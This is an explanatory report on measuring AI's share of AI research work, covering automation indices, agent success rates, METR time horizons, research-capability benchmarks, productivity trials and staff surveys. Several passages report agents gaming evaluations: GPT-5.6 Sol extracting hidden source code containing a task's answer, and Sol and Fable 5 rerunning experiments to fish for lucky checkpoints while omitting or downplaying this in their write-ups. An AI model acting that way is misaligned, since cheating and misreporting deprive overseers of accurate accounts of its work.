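A simple model shows the effect. Suppose each task has an exact automation score, the scores follow a bell curve, and the judge rounds each score to the nearest level. A task then needs a score of at least 3.5 to be rated AL4 or higher, and at least 2.5 to be rated AL3 or higher. In August, 26% of tasks were rated AL4 or higher and 90% were rated AL3 or higher, which implies an average score of about 3.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.52. If the spread was the same in February, an AI-led share of 1% implies an average of about 2.3. The table adds an estimate for May and assumes the same pace for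 another six months.

| Month | Average score | AL4 or above | AL3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 2.3 | 1% | 34% |
| May 2026 | 2.7 | 7% | 67% |
| August 2026 | 3.2 | 26% | 90% |
| November 2026 | 3.6 | 58% | 98% |
| February 2027 | 4.0 | 85% | Over 99% |

In this model, the average task gains the same amount every quarter, just under half a level, but the AI-led share rises by 6 points in one quarter and 32 in another. The share at AL3 or above is already close to its maximum by August, so further progress could hardly raise it.

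The last two rows are illustrative, not a forecast. Real tasks may not form a bell curve, and the step from AL3 to AL4 may be much harder than the one before it. But a large rise in the AI-led share over the next few months would not by itself show that automation was speeding up. The change since February is still not trivial, because the typical task in the model moves up by most of a level in half a year.

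A task can also cross the threshold with little change in how much work AI does. Suppose a researcher used to give an agent five successive instructions and combine the results, but with a newer model gives one instruction and checks the final product. The task has moved from AL3 to AL4, although the agent may be writing the same code as before and the researcher may have saved only half an hour. Conversely, if an agent becomes twice as fast at a task but still needs close direction, the AI-led share doesn't change. Reporting the share at every level each month would show more of this movement than a single threshold can.

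### Twenty lines of research

A percentage of tasks also leaves out how the tasks fit together. Imagine a company with 20 lines of research, one of which is sparse attention. Each line has five tasks: choosing the idea, designing the experiment, writing the code, running it and analysing the results. AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks.

The 26 AI-led tasks could be spread across all 20 lines, with one in each of 14 lines and two in each of the other six. People would then still be closely involved in at least three of the five tasks in every line, and would have several chances to notice a bad design or change direction.

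Alternatively, the AI-led tasks could be clustered, with 25 of them in five lines and one in a sixth. In those five lines, AI would lead every task from the choice of idea to the analysis, and people would only supervise and approve. A mistake in the design could then pass through the code, the run and the analysis because no person was working closely enough on the problem to spot it.

The AI-led share is 26% in both companies, but AI systems already do a quarter of the second company's research in response to high-level requests. If the 26 AI-led tasks were scattered at random among the 100, the chance of even one complete line, let alone five, would be less than 2%, so finding one would be good evidence that the company had handed over whole projects.

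A third arrangement may be closer to current practice. AI could lead coding in all 20 lines and the running of experiments in six, which also adds up to 26. No line would be wholly AI-led, but the company would depend on AI for coding in every line.

To tell these cases apart, a company would have to record which project each task belongs to. If "writing experiment code" gets one rating for the whole company, a project that has handed its coding to AI will look the same as one that hasn't. The index could usefully add the longest unbroken chain of AI-led tasks in each project. This still wouldn't show who decides which models to deploy, since deployment may come after the chain ends.

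### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. For its September 2026 report, the company used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July.

OpenAI followed this in November with estimates of how often agents succeed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of task:

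| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. It also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

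*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article on the news site TechRadar, describes agents as failing at 75% of complex inference coding tasks. That 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a hint from a researcher, so it should not all be treated as failure or wasted effort. OpenAI's September report found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, agents were completing more than 70% of such tasks when successes with help are included.

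OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks with no clear outcome. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks and the classifier cannot tell how 40 of them turned out. If agents succeed at 46% of the other 60, that makes about 28 definite successes, so the true success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. The excluded tasks may also differ from the rest, since it is much easier to tell whether a training run recovered from a crash than whether an agent's research idea was good.

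A change in what researchers delegate can raise the success rate even if agents don't improve. At October's rates, agents would succeed 52% of the time if half their tasks were monitoring and half were serving code. If monitoring grew to three quarters of the tasks, the rate would rise to about 66%. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where monitoring was one of the uses of agents that grew notably between January and August. Comparing March with October for a single type of task would remove most of this effect.

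OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% cannot be used to rank the two companies, because the first is a share of attempts at tasks of a certain length and the second is a share of a company's research. The rules on human help also differ. Under Epoch AI's definition, a task still counts as AI-led if a person corrects the agent along the way, while OpenAI's October figures include only successes without help.

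A success rate depends on which tasks researchers delegate, so it can move in the opposite direction from AI's share of the work. Suppose a team has 100 tasks a month. In spring it delegates only the 20 that look easiest, and agents complete 12, a success rate of 60%. By autumn the team trusts its agents enough to delegate 80, including many hard ones, and they complete 36. The success rate has fallen to 45%, but the share of the team's tasks that agents complete has risen from 12% to 36%.

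## Tests of whether AI agents can do research alone

AI agents' success rates inside a company depend on which tasks its researchers choose to delegate. In a capability test, an evaluator instead chooses the tasks in advance, gives an agent tools and a budget, and scores the result. The scores are evidence of what a company could delegate, but it may still prefer to have people do work that agents can do. If the best agents fail at a kind of research even under generous conditions, a company that delegates it to them should expect poor work.

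The limit is only approximate because evaluators mostly test public models, while the leading companies have stronger ones that they haven't released, and because a better set-up can get more out of the same model. Evaluators sometimes get early access. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and, with some uncertainty, thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D.

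### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which rates an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, not the time the agent runs. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest, it relies mainly on expert estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

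probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is eight hours and *k* is 1, the agent should complete 80% of two-hour tasks but only a third of 16-hour ones.

GPT-5 had about a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is called its time horizon. The 50% is an average over tasks of roughly that length. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than a researcher who already knows the code.

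METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Some of its tasks come from RE-Bench, an early benchmark of seven research-engineering problems. By early 2026 the best models were solving some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could no longer determine the upper limit of their ability. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but having one programmer complete a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

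METR added harder tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, up from about an hour in March 2025. The paper estimates the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all off by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

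Even an accurate doubling time for AI time horizons does not show that ability is growing steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

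Some agents also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task. It cheated so often that its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

The most important limit is that METR's horizon tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, while work inside a company is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The companies measure task length differently from METR, which may explain part of the gap, but a factor of 30 is hard to explain by method alone.

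### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could carry out a whole research project, from the idea to the final analysis. The task was to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training on large amounts of data. The human benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (worth thousands of dollars) and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

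Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement over the existing method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that improvement, but it made training much slower, and part of its gain came from rerunning nearly identical experiments. At similar training times, and without the gain from reruns, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report (2026).

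The reruns were dishonest, and they also made it harder to tell which methods work. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores. If a useless method is run ten times and the scores follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Keeping that checkpoint makes the method look effective. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all in its write-up. A manager who used these write-ups to choose between variants would have been choosing partly on noise.

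By the time Epoch AI finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which it did not credit, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several negative results. Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Agents struggled to make a known idea work, so a lack of ideas can't be the only reason they fell short.

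Epoch AI compared the agents with a method that had already succeeded, and many people who try to invent a training method fail too. The percentages therefore do not mean that an agent is 15% or 2% as good as a human researcher. The test also covers only one invention.

### Answering unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions that had no single score to improve. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI model use, further credits for experiments, and web access.

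Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the answers in detail.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, but tested them on small handmade or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

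The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. Over dozens of rounds of review, the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. An AI system can evidently recognise a bad result without choosing the right next step.

The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models have replaced Opus 4.8. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software produced nearly all of the same failures, so the original software probably didn't cause them.

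### Choosing experiments

Projects like these require both judgment and coding, so when an agent fails, it is hard to tell which one caused the failure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. It defines "research taste" as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark sets the problem in advance and measures the other two skills.

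The model under test acts as the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher then decides what to try next. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher gets no credit for being a better programmer. Each attempt can use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours of computation, within a limit of 120 hours overall. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts.

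Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They had the same Coder and budgets, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The human standard was the best expert attempt on each task, while the models' results were averages over six attempts, so the comparison somewhat favoured the humans.

The main score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computation to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

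The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be right because research has diminishing returns. Suppose an expert gets 90% of the way to a final score in 10 hours and needs another 30 hours for the rest. A model that is always 11% ahead of the expert would reach the expert's final score in 10 hours. Its compute multiplier would be 4, although its own final result would be only 11% better.

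The models still handled random variation poorly, which matters when choosing which variant to keep. The strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed to check for this variation, while Epoch AI's agents exploited it. Either habit can lead a team to keep a variant that isn't better.

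Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model label 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, and 72% of them combined existing methods, so the tasks may not have required invention. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran its own research tests, also found no fundamentally new method, though models differed greatly in which experiments they chose.

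Separating the Researcher from the Coder doesn't seem to hold models back. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 as a Researcher and 0.80 when it did everything itself. Models probably look more capable than they are because the benchmark's tasks are small and quick to score, unlike a core training run. But an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while a human attempt cost $9,123, so Opus 5.5 might do better with the same budget.

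### Predicting which idea will work

A good prediction can make an experiment unnecessary. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen and others, 2025) reports that standard models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than random guessing at picking the better of two research ideas, even with an agent that looked up related papers. A system the researchers built specially for the task sometimes beat human experts. A score near chance may therefore show only that nobody has yet adapted a model to the task.

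*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports this reading. Specially trained small models matched or beat the leading general models at comparing research ideas. The training data came from public leaderboards and covered only language processing. The work did not establish whether the predictions help researchers shortlist better ideas.

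Choosing among many variants is also harder than choosing between two. Suppose a system picks the better of two variants 70% of the time, and a team uses it to run a knockout tournament among eight. The best variant has to win three comparisons, so it wins the tournament only about 34% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. *rTaste* (2026) lists newer tests that are closer to choosing among many variants, including one in which models predict which of several training recipes will reach the lowest loss, a standard measure of error.

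Jaffe and Sherburn used 1,173 experiments from TasteVal to test whether models could predict an experiment's actual score. The models could see the earlier results from the same attempt. Each error was measured relative to the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Assuming that the next score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.61, while random variation made an average error of at least 0.21 unavoidable. The best models have closed about half of this gap. At the current rate, models would close 90% of it by about October 2030. Jaffe and Sherburn report no human predictions for comparison.

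### Choosing without a score

In most of these tests, the designers have already decided what counts as a better result. Jaffe and Sherburn removed this help from four of their tasks by hiding the scoring method and the data used for checking progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop was statistically significant, as there were only four tasks. The human experts never tried this version, so the results don't show whether people would have coped better.

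Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets chosen to resemble the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on held-out training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. A team choosing between variants of sparse attention has a similar problem, because its tests can only approximate how people will use the model.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

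Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that bias would be a poor judge of whether to keep its own variant or a colleague's.

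*IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well AI agents anticipate which problems and methods a research community goes on to pursue. This is an imperfect standard, because an agent could score badly for spotting a good direction that everyone else missed. But in a blinded comparison, experts judged the AI proposals that didn't match later papers to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that didn't match the AI proposals. Unusual preferences alone therefore don't explain the gap between what the agents proposed and what researchers pursued.

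### Skill and authority

An AI system's skill at choosing which research to pursue doesn't show that a company lets it make that decision. A system that predicts results better than experts may only produce a ranking that researchers can ignore. Opus 5.5 had already beaten TasteVal's human standard when the UK AI Security Institute published its *Technical primer* on November 30, 2026, but the primer still described people as setting research priorities and judging which ideas and results to pursue.

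AI agents may be choosing which experimental variants to pursue even if tests show that they choose badly. An agent that runs 50 small experiments overnight, for example, has to drop most of the variants before anyone sees them. A company might accept this because checking every choice would take too much of its researchers' time, or because mistakes in small experiments are easy to correct.

TasteVal gave models much the same authority even though they differed greatly in ability. Opus 5.5, for example, was about 85 times as efficient with compute as GPT-4. Each model decided which experiments to run and could mark one submission as its official entry. GPT-4 almost never marked one, so a fixed rule usually picked its submission with the best validation score.

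## Trials and staff surveys of how much AI helps

An agent that does poor research on its own can still be useful to a researcher who directs it and checks its work. This uplift is the difference between what a person produces with AI and what they would have produced without it. Nobody can directly observe what the same person would have produced without AI. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which tasks people must do without AI, then compare those tasks with the rest. In a survey, people estimate the difference themselves.

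### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, which ran from February to June 2025. METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on their usual open-source projects. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years.

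Each programmer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took two hours on average. They logged their own times, usually while recording their screens.

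Listing the tasks in advance means the result doesn't depend on counts of lines of code or commits, which AI can increase even if people get no more done.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

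Forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without), but the programmers misjudged how AI affected those times. This is a problem for staff surveys, which rely on people to judge that effect.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and relied on background knowledge that the AI tools lacked. The projects were also large and complex, and the tools were unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might have sped up work on small or unfamiliar projects. AI research includes work like the tasks in the trial, such as changing the attention code in a company's main training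 system, as well as smaller jobs, such as writing a throwaway script to plot the results.

The 19% is now a historical figure, because the time horizons of the best public models have grown more than twentyfold since the trial.

### Why METR changed the design

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, for $50 an hour. In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that it considered the data unreliable and would change the trial's design.

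The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. This had already happened to some extent in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

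Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that each take an hour with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI. All ten would take 48 hours by hand and 12 with AI, a saving of 75%. If the programmer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, it will show no saving.

Some programmers also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, so they struggled to report how long each took. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI was helping more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much more.

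Each alternative METR is considering has a drawback. If METR chose the tasks, programmers could not hold any back, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Assigning each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but the keenest AI users would be even less likely to sign up. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more of them to take part.

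An AI company could require its staff to take part. But the more AI helps, the more work the company loses by taking it away for a trial, and that is also when the trial's result would matter most.

### How one researcher can report both 1.5x and 4x

Without a trial, a company can estimate how long its employees' work with AI would have taken by hand. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) did this for seven of METR's technical staff and found time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on tasks they did with Claude Code. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift, because doing some tasks ten times as fast does not create ten times as much value.

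The choice of tasks explains much of the difference. In a note on how people switch between tasks, METR (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks (the work people did before they had AI), the speed-up on new tasks (the work they choose to do with it), and the increase in the value of their output. If people use their time well, the increase in value should be between the two speed-ups.

Before using AI, a researcher might spend 25 hours of a 40-hour week reading, planning and talking to colleagues, and 15 hours coding. If AI makes the coding nine times as fast but doesn't help with anything else, the same work takes 26 hours and 40 minutes. The speed-up on old tasks is therefore 40 divided by 26.7, or 1.5.

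However, the researcher still codes for 15 hours a week and now produces code that would have taken 135 hours by hand. Including the other 25 hours of work, the new week's work would have taken 160 hours without AI instead of 40, so the speed-up on new tasks is a factor of four.

The value of the output depends on how useful the extra code is. The simple formula that Kwa applied to Anthropic's code gives an increase by a factor of 9^0.375, or about 2.3.

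Redwood Research also distinguishes between making workers faster and hiring more of them. Without AI, the researcher could match the new output by working 2.3 times as fast at everything. A group of ordinary researchers could also match it, but they would have to divide up the work and explain it to one another. For example, if *n* people produce *n*^0.6 times as much as one person, matching the output would take about four people.

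| Question about the same researcher | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much longer would the old week's work take without AI? | 1.5 times |
| How much faster would the researcher have to work without AI to produce equal value? | 2.3 times |
| How many such researchers, without AI, would produce equal value? | About 4 |
| How much longer would this week's work take without AI? | 4 times |

All four answers are true, so a company that asks its staff how much more productive they are may get any of them.

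The speed-up on new tasks is most misleading when people do a task only because AI has made it much less work, as with some of the code in Codex. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", and its mathematical companion to the note shows that they are the worst case. Such tasks seem to be common. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, 27% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done.

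### The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview

Answers to Anthropic's staff surveys can be interpreted in several of these ways. The *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time", so a researcher who had built three dashboards that nobody needed could honestly choose a high figure.

The samples have also been small. Sixteen people answered the survey for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, a document that Anthropic publishes with each model. They estimated their gains at 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. Leaving out one answer of 700% would lower the mean to about 115%.

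For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic polled about 130 people on Slack about their productivity gain relative to no AI. Anthropic reports in the system card that the geometric mean of their answers was on the order of four times. A geometric mean gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary average does. If half the people answered two and half answered eight, the geometric mean would be four and the ordinary average would be five.

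Anthropic did not present this as a fourfold acceleration of its research, and estimated that the pace had less than doubled. It also investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but they were smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

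Redwood Research argues that the fourfold figure can't be taken literally. That would mean AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings, writing and thinking, which Redwood considers very unlikely. Redwood guesses that the equivalent speedup is about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. If it believed the fourfold figure, it would shorten its median forecast for AI that can automate coding from four years to about 1.3 years.

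Amdahl's law supports part of this argument, since AI would have to take over at least three quarters of the old work to speed up old tasks fourfold. A fourfold speed-up is easy to reach on new tasks, as the researcher example shows. METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents were thinking of new tasks.

Redwood's own figure of 1.55 is much less certain. Redwood calls it a low-confidence guess, and it is based partly on an impression that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the true figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Kwa later estimated nearly the same quantity at about 2.5, which could be too low. If AI also made non-coding work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's simplest calculation would give 3.2 instead of 2.8.

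One reader of Redwood's post objected that even people who worked four times as fast wouldn't write as much code by hand as they now produce with AI, because they would spend more of their time on other things. Comparing the two cases therefore means judging the value of two different sets of work, which is harder than judging time.

### Asking about value

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

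If the same relationship held at Anthropic, a fourfold speed-up would correspond to a 1.9- to 2.7-fold increase in value. This conversion is rough because most respondents worked elsewhere and all chose to take part. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

METR found some reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

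Two of the questions should have given nearly the same answer, but the results differed noticeably. One asked how long the person would take, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's, and the other asked what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first should answer "half" to the second.

Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times. METR's trial was under way at the time, and its programmers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, a gain of 1.25 times, when it had actually slowed them down. The two groups did different work, but their similar estimates show that surveys can agree and still be wrong.

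### Could Claude replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic also uses staff surveys to judge whether a model has become dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate R&D. The model had done too well on most of Anthropic's automated tests for those tests to rule out that ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Its most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

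METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with the survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 45% and at 0.1% would have ticked the same box, even though a 45% chance would be alarming in a risk report.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had since become more pessimistic about the model. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. But Anthropic followed up only on the high answers, so anyone who had wrongly ticked "unlikely" had no similar chance to correct it, and the follow-up could only lower the result.

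Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, published in May 2026, METR objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its title referred to a stricter tier of Anthropic's safety rules, and its introduction described the survey as a main input for deciding whether that tier applied. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

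METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of research.

Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic didn't question them further this time but suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers.

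Before any follow-up, about the same share of respondents gave a high answer for Opus 4.6 (five of 16) as for the much stronger Mythos Preview (five of 18). People may have raised their standard for a junior researcher as the models improved, or the samples may have been too small to show a difference.

Anthropic later published a longer survey about Mythos Preview that asked about specific abilities separately. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that most respondents didn't expect the model to fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But they thought it would probably manage clearly defined tasks that take a week, and gave it nearly even odds on ambiguous ones. These answers are more useful because Anthropic can check them by giving the model week-long tasks.

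### What a better survey would ask

A better survey would first ask about value, as METR does when it asks how long it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It would then ask the same people how long last month's actual tasks would have taken without AI. Comparing the two answers would show how much of the reported gain comes from extra tasks that AI made quick to do.

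For questions about replacing researchers, METR recommends neutral wording and letting people enter any percentage, or at least adding an option below 1%. It also wants companies to use larger samples, and to report how long respondents had used the model, because people who have just received a new model may think first of the tasks it does well. Any follow-up should include a random selection of respondents, not only those who gave alarming answers.

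METR and Redwood disagree about whom to survey. METR suggests managers or people who study productivity, since they may judge a team's output more objectively than its members do. Redwood prefers employees who understand the different definitions of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting, even if they don't represent the whole staff. These employees would misread the question less often, but they may share assumptions about how fast AI is improving. A company could survey both groups and publish their answers separately.

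A company that surveys its staff should publish the exact questions and the full range of answers. Redwood asks companies to disclose how long people spent on a survey and whether management believes the result. Ideally, Redwood would have an outside organisation run the same survey at every AI company. Finding out who makes high-stakes decisions requires separate questions.

None of this would fix people's poor judgment of what they could do without AI. A company could correct for this by timing some respondents on a random sample of tasks with and without AI, and comparing the results with their survey answers. As of May 2026, METR knew of only one study that had combined a survey and an experiment this way, its own 2025 trial.

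METR also asked people how much pay they would give up to keep using AI at work for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary, though some people named more than they earned. Respondents didn't have to act on their answers, so METR suggests making the choice real by taking AI away from some of them for a month. It also suggests asking employers, because they get most of the benefit when an employee is more productive.

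## Headcount, hiring and spending

Employers act on their own estimates of AI's value when they decide whether to hire another researcher. These decisions leave records in staff lists, job advertisements, payrolls and bills for computing power, which can be studied without asking anyone to estimate how they would work without AI. If agents can do a researcher's job, a company should eventually hire fewer researchers and spend more on the chips that run agents. But headcount can rise while AI takes over more of the work, and spending on chips can rise without AI doing a larger share of it.

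### Counting researchers

Chan and colleagues want companies to report how many AI researchers they employ, how senior they are and which teams they work on, excluding business staff and people who build products on top of existing models. Companies would also report how widely researchers' performance varies, using proxies such as salaries, compute budgets or numbers of commits. If a few people who use agents well become much more productive than their colleagues, this variation increases even if headcount stays the same. Commits are now a poor proxy because agents write so much of the code.

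Personnel departments already have most of this information, and outsiders can piece some of it together from sites such as LinkedIn. A fall in headcount would also matter for oversight, because fewer people would be left to check the research. But headcount also depends on funding, the job market and changes in strategy.

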